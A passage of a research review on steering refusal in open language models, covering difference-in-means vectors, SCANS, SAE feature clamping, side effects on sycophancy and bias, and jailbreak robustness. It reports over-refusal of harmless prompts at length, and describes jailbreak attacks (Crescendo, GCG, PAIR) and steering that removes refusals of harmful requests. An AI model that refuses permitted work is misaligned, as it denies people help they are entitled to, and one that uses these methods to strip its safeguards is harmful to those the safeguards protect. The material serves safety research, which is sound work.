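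WildGuard, the safety classifier that Qi and colleagues also used, labeled the responses. Joad and colleagues checked it against three human annotators on XSTest responses. Where the annotators agreed with each other, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching.

The table shows how often Gemma refused prompts as the vector's strength increased. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

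| Source of the vector | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |
| Average of all eleven | 94% / 23% | 96% / 55% | 99% / 86% | 100% / 97% |

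Refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal both rise with steering strength, but refusal of harmful prompts levels off first. On average, raising α from 10 to 30 increased refusal of harmful prompts by only 2 percentage points and over-refusal by 32. Once a model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, extra strength mostly adds unwanted refusals.

The low end of these curves is less reliable. At α = 10, Gemma's over-refusal rate is 20% to 29%, far below its supposed starting rate of 50%. The unsteered Llama refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, though both figures should also have been 50%. The way the prompts were sorted may not have matched how each model behaved in Joad and colleagues' final test. The rise from α = 10 upwards doesn't depend on the starting point.

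Weak steering was somewhat selective on Llama. With the general safety vector at α = 0.75, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 57% and over-refusal from 26% to 32%. At α = 2.5, the strength used for the main results, refusal of harmful prompts was 99% and over-refusal was 100%.

Joad and colleagues write that they chose the smallest α that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stayed below a limit. The α = 100 used in the main results does not seem to fit this rule. Ten of the eleven vectors already made Gemma refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts at α = 10, and at α = 100 Gemma refused between 93% and 100% of the harmless prompts.

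### Why the directions look alike at high strength

Joad and colleagues mainly conclude that all eleven vectors produce nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, as if they were one control knob. At the strengths in their main results, this is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of 100% for both kinds of refusal, whichever vector is used.

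The vectors differ considerably at moderate strength. At α = 60, Gemma's over-refusal ranged from 47% with the vector from incomplete requests to 100% with several of the safety vectors. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the vectors give nearly identical results only at high strength. They maintain that the trade-off appears at every strength, which the table supports.

Simple geometry can explain both observations. Suppose refusal depends mainly on one underlying direction, and two steering vectors have cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 with it. At strength α, they push the model 0.8α and 0.4α along that direction. If a push of 40 is enough to make the model refuse everything, the first vector reaches that point at α = 50 and the second at α = 100. Their refusal rates would therefore differ widely at α = 60 but be the same at α = 100. These numbers are invented, but they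 fit the pattern on Gemma, where the safety vectors reached the ceiling at lower strengths than the others.

Joad and colleagues support this explanation with sparse autoencoders (described in the next section), which break an activation down into many separate features. They found that vectors pointing in different directions draw on largely the same features. The vector from incomplete requests was the one clear exception to the common pattern. It left Qwen refusing 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones, so it did not raise refusal overall.

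The vectors also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and a language model sorted the new refusals by type. With the vector from prompts that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, it replied that it was not capable of stealing. With the vector from incomplete requests, it usually said that it did not understand the request. The effect was weaker on the other two models, which usually cited safety even with the first vector. An operator who steers with the wrong vector could therefore get the intended refusal rate but misleading explanations.

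### What the difference in means contains

A vector computed as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts captures more than refusal, because the two groups also differ in harmfulness and often in topic and style. Joad and colleagues tested this by comparing two vectors. The first was the usual difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The second was the difference between harmless prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

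The usual vector therefore seems to reflect the difference between harmful and harmless content more than refusal itself. Adding it may make the later layers process a harmless prompt as if it were harmful, so the model refuses. For the same reason, a vector derived from plainly harmful prompts isn't necessarily the best tool for removing refusals of harmless ones.

The choice of harmless prompts can also affect the vector. For nine of the eleven vectors, Joad and colleagues took the unsuitable prompts from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, WildGuardMix. Any difference in style between the two datasets then becomes part of the vector. The published similarities between vectors suggest this happened. The safety vector from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that call for different kinds of refusal, had similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with the four non-safety vectors from the same dataset.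 The safety vector whose unsuitable and harmless prompts both came from WildGuardMix had similarities of only 0.13 to 0.31 with those four.

Joad and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that the vectors only reflect the subjects of the prompts. Every category covered many subjects. They also rewrote the 32 safety prompts so that each kept its subject but invited a refusal based on the model's abilities. Steering Gemma with the resulting vector raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Five similar rewrites had much smaller effects or none.

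### Is refusal one direction or several?

The dispute mixes the claim that a single direction is enough to control refusal with the claim that only one such direction exists. Joad and colleagues' results contradict the second. On Gemma, nearly all of their eleven vectors could make the model refuse, even though the similarities between the vectors ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with many between 0.4 and 0.6.

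In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim. They defined steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control, meaning control improves up to that number and then levels off. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the intended change and stayed coherent. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

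For safety refusals, one direction was enough, and adding more made little difference. Different ways of computing the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well, with three methods succeeding on Qwen and two on Llama. This supports Arditi and colleagues' claim that one direction is enough and Joad and colleagues' claim that several different directions can work.

Wang and colleagues also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, such as when a system prompt tells the model to decline every request. Even five directions did not reliably control this kind of refusal. On Llama they failed to suppress it, and on Qwen they made the responses less coherent. The directions for safety refusal also had little effect on it.

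This doesn't necessarily mean that general refusal is more complex inside the model. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless prompts. For general refusals, they compared a refusal with a helpful response to the same harmless question, and took the activation at the end of the response. By that point the model has already refused, so the activation may contain little about what caused the refusal. A model that refuses because of a system prompt may also be just following an instruction. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of contrast for both types of refusal.

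Son and colleagues compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge, using more closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. A set might contain a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, a request for a real person's private number, and a harmless, answerable version of each. Subtracting each answerable version removes most of the effect of topic and wording. This may partly explain why the similarities they found between the two kinds of refusal vector, 0.70 to 0.79, are higher than those Joad and colleagues found between many of their safety and non-safety vectors. Son and colleagues also took their similarities from the layer where the vectors agreed most, while Joad and colleagues used one fixed layer for Gemma.

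Son and colleagues then split each direction, a vector of length 1, into a part shared by both types and a remainder specific to one. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow directly from the cosine similarities, so they are not further evidence of a large overlap. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, the shared part has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.94 when $c$ is 0.75.

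Son and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate safety refusals from matched answerable prompts, and it was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%, so the two kinds of refusal overlap unevenly. The part specific to knowledge refusals became pronounced only in the last layers, and in one published example, adding the specific parts changed the reason the model gave. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on a reason. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different vectors lead to similar refusal rates but different explanations.

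On two of their models, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-in-means vector with two vectors they trained by different methods, applying all three at the same layer. The vectors were not very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but they acted through mostly the same internal connections. For each vector, about 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

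Cheng and colleagues also found that the vector works mostly by changing what information the attention mechanism takes from earlier tokens, and has little effect on how much weight each token gets. They steered their models towards refusal on 100 harmless instructions while holding either the attention weights or the information at its unsteered values. With the weights frozen, the models still answered only 3 to 14 of the instructions. With the information frozen, they answered 49 to 99. Across all their tests, which also covered steering away from refusal, freezing the weights reduced the effect of steering by 8.83% on average.

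The similarities that Cheng and colleagues measured are compatible with a shared mechanism. If two vectors each have a similarity of 0.65 with the same underlying direction, and the rest of each is unrelated, their similarity to each other is only 0.65², or about 0.42, though both would still push the model towards refusal.

The studies mostly agree that any one of many directions is enough to control safety refusals, and that these directions seem to act through much the same mechanism. They disagree more about other refusals. Joad and colleagues could increase refusal with most of their non-safety vectors, while Wang and colleagues found no reliable control of general refusal. But Wang and colleagues also required their directions to suppress refusal, which is a harder test, and they studied refusals ordered by a system prompt. Joad and colleagues also found that a safety direction accounts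 for only part of the refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests. None of these studies tested a model larger than 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues caution that the directions might be more distinct in models of 70 billion or more.

### SCANS: choosing the sign for each prompt

As with contrastive decoding, one way to avoid the trade-off is to choose for each prompt whether to add or subtract the vector. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) tried this to reduce over-refusal in *SCANS* (AAAI 2025). They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer from 64 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

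SCANS steers only the middle layers, a choice based on which words its vectors favoured when passed through the model's output step. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, vectors from the middle layers favoured words such as "reject" and "cannot", while those from the early and late layers favoured unrelated fragments.

The sign depends on how the activations change when the software adds a short agreement, such as "Sure", after the user's prompt. Cao and colleagues reasoned that the final activation of a pseudo-harmful prompt can look much like that of a harmful one, because the model is about to refuse both. After "Sure", the two should separate, as the model moves towards an ordinary answer in one case and a harmful answer in the other. SCANS subtracts the activation after "Sure" from the activation before it. It then measures the cosine similarity between this change and the average change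 for the 64 harmful prompts, averaged over several middle and late layers. The result, $s$, determines the sign:

$$h' = h + \sigma\alpha v, \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s < T \\ +1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the similarity is below the threshold $T$, SCANS treats the prompt as harmless and subtracts the refusal vector. Otherwise, it adds the vector. Unlike AdaCD, which can change the sign from one token to the next, SCANS keeps one sign for the whole response.

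Cao and colleagues tested SCANS on two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. The table gives refusal rates before and after.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | XSTest, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 100% → 93.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 88.0% → 87.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 98.0% → 93.5% |

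Cao and colleagues summarise these results as reductions of 24.7% on XSTest and 26.3% on OKTest. These are percentage points, averaged over the four models. The relative reductions are much larger, since average over-refusal on XSTest fell from 32.5% to 7.8%. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases, but also checked responses by hand. Other abilities suffered little, with the quality of summaries, for example, changing by about 1%.

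But SCANS also made all four models refuse fewer harmful XSTest questions (last column), by 3.5 points on average and by 6.5 points on the smaller Llama 2. On Malicious, a separate set of 100 harmful questions, SCANS raised the smaller Vicuna's refusal rate from 76% to 98%, presumably because it recognised most of these questions as harmful and added the vector. XSTest's harmful questions are probably harder to recognise because they closely resemble its harmless ones.

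Recognition mistakes are more serious with SCANS than with a fixed vector, because SCANS steers the model towards answering any request it classifies as harmless. If that request is actually harmful, the model may comply when it would have refused without steering. The threshold relies on 64 plainly worded requests from AdvBench, and a disguised request may produce a different change after "Sure". Later methods that steer only some inputs face the same risk.

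## Clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, and what else changed

A difference-in-means vector captures more than refusal, a problem that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might avoid. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If one stood for refusal, an operator could increase it without changing the others.

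*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, first released in November 2024 and revised in May 2025) is an early study of clamping a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Steering made the model refuse far more harmful requests, but the model also refused many more harmless ones and did much worse on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

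### How clamping works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature. For Phi-3 Mini, it turned 3,072 numbers into 24,576 entries, of which only 32 were active at a time. The decoder multiplies each active entry by that feature's direction and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, a close approximation of $x$. O'Brien and colleagues trained the SAE on residual stream activations after the sixth layer, using about 2 billion tokens of web text and conversations. The SAE reconstructed activations far better at this layer than at the others they tried.

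Clamping sets one entry of $z$ to a constant $c$, whatever its value was before. The decoder then produces a changed reconstruction, $\hat{x}'$. To avoid losing what the SAE failed to capture, the software also adds back the original error, $x - \hat{x}$:

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's original value and $d_i$ is its unit-length direction. The second step follows because the decoder only adds directions together, so everything except the clamped feature cancels out. Clamping is therefore activation addition with a strength that varies from token to token.

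Suppose the refusal feature has a value of 5 on a token in a harmful request and 0 on a token in a harmless one. Clamping it to 12 raises the first value by 7 and the second by 12. Because the feature is now the same on both tokens, later layers have to use other features to distinguish the two requests. This is a reason to expect the same trade-off as with a fixed refusal vector.

### Finding feature 22373

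O'Brien and colleagues found their candidate features with a single prompt, which asked Phi-3 Mini to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and they listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12, one at a time, and tested the model on 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set, which contains safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised. Only five features raised refusal of unsafe prompts by more than 10 percentage points. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising the refusal rate on these prompts from about 58% to 97%.

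However, clamping feature 22373 also raised refusal of safe prompts from about 6% to 65%. The runner-up, feature 20528, was more selective, and with it the model refused 84% of the unsafe prompts and only 18% of the safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 for their main experiments because it affected unsafe prompts most strongly, so their main results may exaggerate how much over-refusal SAE steering has to cause. They also drew the 250 prompts from the test set later used for evaluation, which could make the WildGuard results look slightly too good.

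In early trials, the model's responses mostly began to change at clamp values above 10. O'Brien and colleagues chose 10 as a compromise between safety and helpfulness, and 12 for uses where safety matters more.

### Refusal, attacks and accuracy

The table compares the two clamp values with the unmodified model and with a system prompt. The prompt told the model to be responsible and to stop responding if a user kept asking for the same thing in different ways.

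| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 69.50% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 18.10% |
| Harmful XSTest questions refused | 90.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 96.50% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% | 55.20% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | 29.36% |
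| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 68.00% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% | 67.20% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 83.50% |

Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 5 percentage points, but it also increased refusal of safe ones by 28 points and halved accuracy on GSM8K. At 12, the model scored 36% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

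In the multi-turn attacks, which used a method called Crescendo, GPT-4o began with an innocent question on a topic and moved towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. O'Brien and colleagues ran 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics. On average, the system prompt reduced successful attacks more than clamping did, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it was a much weaker defence against single WildGuard prompts, and caused more over-refusal on XSTest than either clamp value.

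The system prompt's effect also varied widely by topic. Attacks seeking malware succeeded 8% of the time with the prompt and 80% without it, but attacks seeking instructions for a Molotov cocktail rose from 88% to 97%. Clamping to 12 reduced attack success on all five topics. The average success rate reported for the system prompt may also be unreliable, because an appendix gives 71.2% for what appears to be the same prompt. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap between their baselines to the difficulty of using a language model as judge. It is therefore uncertain whether the prompt or the clamp works better in long conversations.

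Clamping worked best against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a request to make the model start its answer with "Sure". O'Brien and colleagues clamped features 20528 and 22373 together to only 4, and the attack's success rate fell from 53.75% to 13.00%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. But they had optimised the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who knew about the steering could optimise against the steered model, which would be a harder test.

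Stopping attacks written in ordinary language took much stronger steering. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the target model complies. PAIR succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 87% of the time with feature 22373 clamped to 4. Its success rate fell to 10% only at a clamp value of 12, where accuracy had already collapsed.

### Why accuracy fell

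The steered model answered the benchmark questions but got more of them wrong. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among its answers and found none. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including subjects like mathematics that have no obvious connection with harm. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other option, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly across the four letters.

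In both published GSM8K examples, the steered model gave only a number, even though the prompt contained worked solutions for it to imitate. Asked how many flats were empty in a 120-flat building that was three-quarters occupied, it answered 270. If it usually skipped the working, that would help explain why GSM8K accuracy fell so far, but two examples are too few to tell.

The SAE's imperfect reconstruction was not the cause. When O'Brien and colleagues used the reconstruction without clamping anything, the model scored 66.46% on MMLU and 85.67% on GSM8K, close to its normal results.

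They also clamped feature 216, which they had found in the same Molotov refusal but which had nothing to do with safety. Clamping it made the model talk about Western philosophy even when nobody had asked about it. In one response, the model credited the "artist and philosopher Alan Turing" with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Clamping this feature could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature.

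The abstract suggests that refusal features may be unusually entangled with general abilities, but the philosophy result suggests a broader problem with clamping features at high values. That result is only one comparison, and testing a random direction of the same length would have been another useful control.

O'Brien and colleagues don't offer a mechanism, but one may be that the SAE's feature directions overlap. The SAE has 24,576 of them in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. If the refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated feature, a push of 12 along the first also moves the activation by 1.2 along the second. Many such small shifts could add up to a large disturbance, and they would all grow with the clamp value.

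Multiplying the feature's existing value, instead of replacing it, leaves a prompt unchanged if the feature is absent. With a factor of 100, over-refusal on XSTest rose slightly and accuracy did not drop. Above a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy dropped sharply, so the encoder must have assigned the refusal feature at least a small value on many ordinary exam questions.

Steering only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe avoided most of the damage. The model then refused 85.90% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.10% of safe ones, and its MMLU accuracy was 66.19%. The refusal test favoured this method because O'Brien and colleagues used WildGuard's own classifier both to flag the prompts and to judge the responses.

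### The same method on Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, with a new SAE and new features. The better of the two features they tested gave these results:

| Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
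| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |

The general pattern is the same, but the side effects at low strength are smaller. At a strength of 1.5, refusal of unsafe prompts rose by 13 points, refusal of safe ones rose by 4, and accuracy barely changed. Between 2.5 and 3.0, GSM8K accuracy collapsed while safety improved by only 2 points. An operator who checked only refusal rates would miss this collapse. The paper's main text gives an over-refusal rate of 60.65% on XSTest at 2.5, but the appendix gives 8.00%. The higher figure matches the GSM8K score exactly, so it is probably a copying error.

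### Side effects on sycophancy, bias and moral judgement

Benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic cover only some of the possible side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured many more, using a benchmark that combines 18 datasets and was first released in September 2025. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods based on vectors, not SAEs. They also steered refusal in the opposite direction from O'Brien and colleagues, trying to make the models answer harmful requests.

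They summarise the side effects in each area with a single number, which they call entanglement:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the model's normal score on dataset $d$, and $n$ is the number of datasets in the area. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as well as losses, and large changes get more weight. If two scores change by 10 and 0 points, entanglement is about 7, while the average change is 5. The next table shows the results of steering refusal, averaged over the models and methods. The last column gives the share of the squared changes that were for the worse.

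| Area | What the tests cover | Entanglement (points) | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring a brand, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations | 12.9 | 99% |
| Normative judgement | Everyday moral questions | 9.7 | 92% |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, distorting a user's text | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | Unsupported claims, contradicting a given text | 3.2 | 72% |
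| Bias | Stereotypes, agreement with toxic statements | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | Science and other exam questions | 0.9 | 93% |

Sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and the tendency to prolong conversations both increased significantly. These averages probably understate the side effects of successful steering, because only two of the five methods had much effect on refusal. On validation prompts, the models answered 54% to 80% of harmful requests under those two methods, compared with at most 7% under the other three.

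Removing refusal severely damaged Llama's moral judgement and made it more biased, but had negligible effects on Qwen's moral judgement and bias. Removing refusal therefore does not necessarily make a model more toxic or immoral, but the absence of these effects in one model is weak evidence that another will be unaffected.

The social behaviours are also harder to measure than the rest. Siu and colleagues used about 110 prompts for each, with GPT-4o as judge. In earlier tests, this judge's ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The team recommends treating these results as trends rather than precise measurements.

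Reasoning barely changed in these tests, but Phi-3 Mini's accuracy collapsed. Differences between the studies may explain this. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal. The two successful methods also removed or shifted an existing part of the activation, whereas clamping to 12 usually adds a large new one. The studies also used different models, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

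Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, arguing that it makes a model refuse everything. That is true at high strength, but Phi-3 Mini still answered 59% of safe WildGuard prompts at a clamp value of 10. It is still unknown whether moderate steering towards refusal also affects sycophancy or moral judgement. They hypothesise that entanglement may come from superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions and their directions overlap.

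### What later SAE studies add

A feature that is active during a refusal may relate more to the wording of refusals than to recognising harm. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a small model's refusal direction down into features for hedging, polite phrasing, official-sounding language and apology. Only one of these writes the opening token, which carries the direction's causal effect. O'Brien and colleagues searched for features in the text of a refusal, so their method could easily pick up such features. If feature 22373 is one of them, it is less surprising that clamping it made the model refuse safe prompts too.

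Joad and colleagues chose features by comparing how often each one was active on harmful prompts the model refused and on harmless prompts it answered. This method uses many prompts instead of one but, like the usual difference in means, it doesn't separate recognizing harm from refusing.

Clamp values can also come from the model's own activations. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), an experiment on Gemma-2-9B set 250 features to their average values on the type of prompt associated with them. With features linked to content-safety refusals, the model refused 8 of 50 harmless questions and described learning Spanish as "potentially dangerous". With features linked to statements about being a language model, it deflected 7 of the 50, for example by saying it could not personally learn a language. Random features of matching size caused no refusals in 150 attempts, so the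 effect was specific to the selected features. Those features caused refusals of harmless questions even at values that occur naturally.

Researchers have also become more careful about broken output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a search for the lowest strength at which a feature raises refusal by 10 percentage points, with collapsed responses removed before scoring. This prevents gibberish from distorting the refusal rate, but it also removes evidence of damage, so the rate is informative only alongside the share of responses removed.

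## Steering against over-refusal: safe on familiar prompts, weaker on disguised ones

Steering can reduce over-refusal by pushing a model towards answering, but the model may then answer harmful requests too, and a test with plainly worded requests may not reveal this. In a paper presented at EACL in March 2026, Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four open models, using the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak text. Most of the steered models answered more harmless prompts and handled plain harmful requests about as safely as before. With jailbreak text added, every method made every model less safe.

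### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only the intended behaviour. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds:

| Kind | What should stay the same | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and abilities unrelated to refusal | Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K |
| Control | Related behaviour worth keeping, here the safe handling of harmful requests | Plain requests from JailbreakBench |
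| Robust | The same related behaviour under distribution shift | The same requests with jailbreak text in front |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, so fluent text usually has low perplexity.

Steering can work on new prompts without having robust specificity. A vector computed from one set of pseudo-harmful prompts might reduce over-refusal just as well on another set but still make the model easier to attack. Of the twelve earlier steering papers that Goyal and Daumé surveyed, only two had examined control specificity, one of them partially, and none had tested robust specificity.

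Their safety score is 1 minus the harm score from Llama Guard 2. It isn't quite a refusal rate, because a harmless response counts as safe even if it doesn't refuse.

### Five ways to compute the vector

Four of the methods learn a direction from wanted and unwanted examples, each consisting of a prompt and a response. The wanted examples are harmless and pseudo-harmful prompts with helpful answers. The unwanted ones are pseudo-harmful prompts with refusals. The methods use these examples differently:

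- DiffMean is difference-in-means, with the unwanted average subtracted from the wanted one.
- LinearProbe trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.
- SSV (supervised steering vector) ignores the unwanted examples. It adjusts the vector until adding it makes the model as likely as possible to produce the wanted responses.
- ReFT-r1 trains one vector to do both jobs, detecting the wanted behaviour and producing it, with a penalty that discourages weak detections.

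All four add the finished vector to the activations at one layer and one token position. In the main experiment, Goyal and Daumé also put harmful prompts with refusals into the wanted group, hoping to preserve those refusals. They left harmful answers out of the unwanted group to avoid teaching the models anything harmful.

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* introduces partial orthogonalization (PartialOR), which starts with two difference-in-means vectors: a true-refusal vector $v$, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, and a false-refusal vector $w$, computed from pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts. The two overlap, so removing $w$ from the activations also weakens refusals that should stay. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, removing the raw false-refusal vector raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%.

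PartialOR therefore takes some or all of the overlap out of $w$ first:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(v \cdot w)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and λ sets how much of the overlap to take out. The software then rescales $w'$ to length 1, giving $u$, and removes whatever part of each activation lies along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The formula as Goyal and Daumé print it has $w$ in a place where $v$ should be, apparently a misprint.

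A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect of λ. Let $v$ be (1, 0) and $w$ be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a harmful request has the activation (5, 2), where the first entry is the strength of true refusal.

| Vector removed | Activation afterwards | True refusal left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw $w$ (λ = 0) | (2.24, −1.68) | 2.24 of 5 |
| Half the overlap taken out (λ = 0.5) | (3.73, −1.40) | 3.73 of 5 |
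| All the overlap taken out (λ = 1) | (5, 0) | 5 of 5 |

With all the overlap removed, Llama 2 complied with only 3.1% of the harmful requests, and its compliance on the hard subset of OR-Bench still rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. A lower λ makes the model answer more borderline requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head, but also makes it somewhat less safe.

### Data, models and jailbreak cases

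Goyal and Daumé drew their 256 training and 100 validation examples from PHTest, JailbreakBench and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

They searched every layer, the last five token positions and several steering strengths. They favoured settings with high compliance on pseudo-harmful prompts and low compliance on harmful ones. The harmful validation prompts contained no jailbreak text, so nothing in the procedure protected the models against disguised requests.

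The robustness test used 25 jailbreak texts sampled from a public collection, with each prepended to 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 cases. The cases are less varied than that total suggests, because they use only 25 different disguises. Nobody had optimised the texts against the steered models, so a determined attacker might do better.

The results on plain requests may slightly overstate how safe the steered models are, because the training and test sets may overlap. Goyal and Daumé used JailbreakBench for both training and a test on 100 requests, and *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* describes JailbreakBench as containing 100 harmful requests.

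### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The top row gives the scores of the unsteered model and the other rows give the change after steering, averaged over three runs. The first two columns show the share of harmless prompts that received a response without refusal wording. Fluency is negative perplexity, so a decrease means less fluent text.

| | OR-Bench, hard | PHTest | Safety, plain | Safety, jailbreak | MMLU | GSM8K | Fluency |
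|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −3.84 |
| DiffMean | +0.15 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| LinearProbe | +0.32 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| SSV | −0.21 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.08 | +0.03 | −0.57 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.07 |
| PartialOR | +0.57 | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

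With LinearProbe, compliance on OR-Bench rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Safety fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on plain harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.25 on the jailbreak cases, where the unsteered model already gave harmful responses 45% of the time.

Goyal and Daumé describe the losses on this model as a 35% to 55% drop in jailbreak robustness. These percentages are relative to the starting score of 0.55, and the absolute losses range from 0.19 to 0.30.

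They also conclude that the methods with the largest gains tend to lose the most robustness. LinearProbe fits this pattern on PHTest, but the OR-Bench results don't. On OR-Bench, PartialOR had by far the largest gain and lost less robustness than DiffMean, which gained only 0.15. SSV made the model answer fewer OR-Bench prompts and still weakened it against jailbreaks. An operator therefore can't assume that a method with a small benefit causes only a small loss of robustness.

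PartialOR's compliance on OR-Bench rose to 1.00. The measure only detects refusal wording, so we don't know how many of those responses were useful.

### The other three models

The other models followed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Each range covers the five methods.

| Model | Change on OR-Bench | Safety, plain: unsteered and change | Safety, jailbreak: unsteered and change |
|---|---|---|---|
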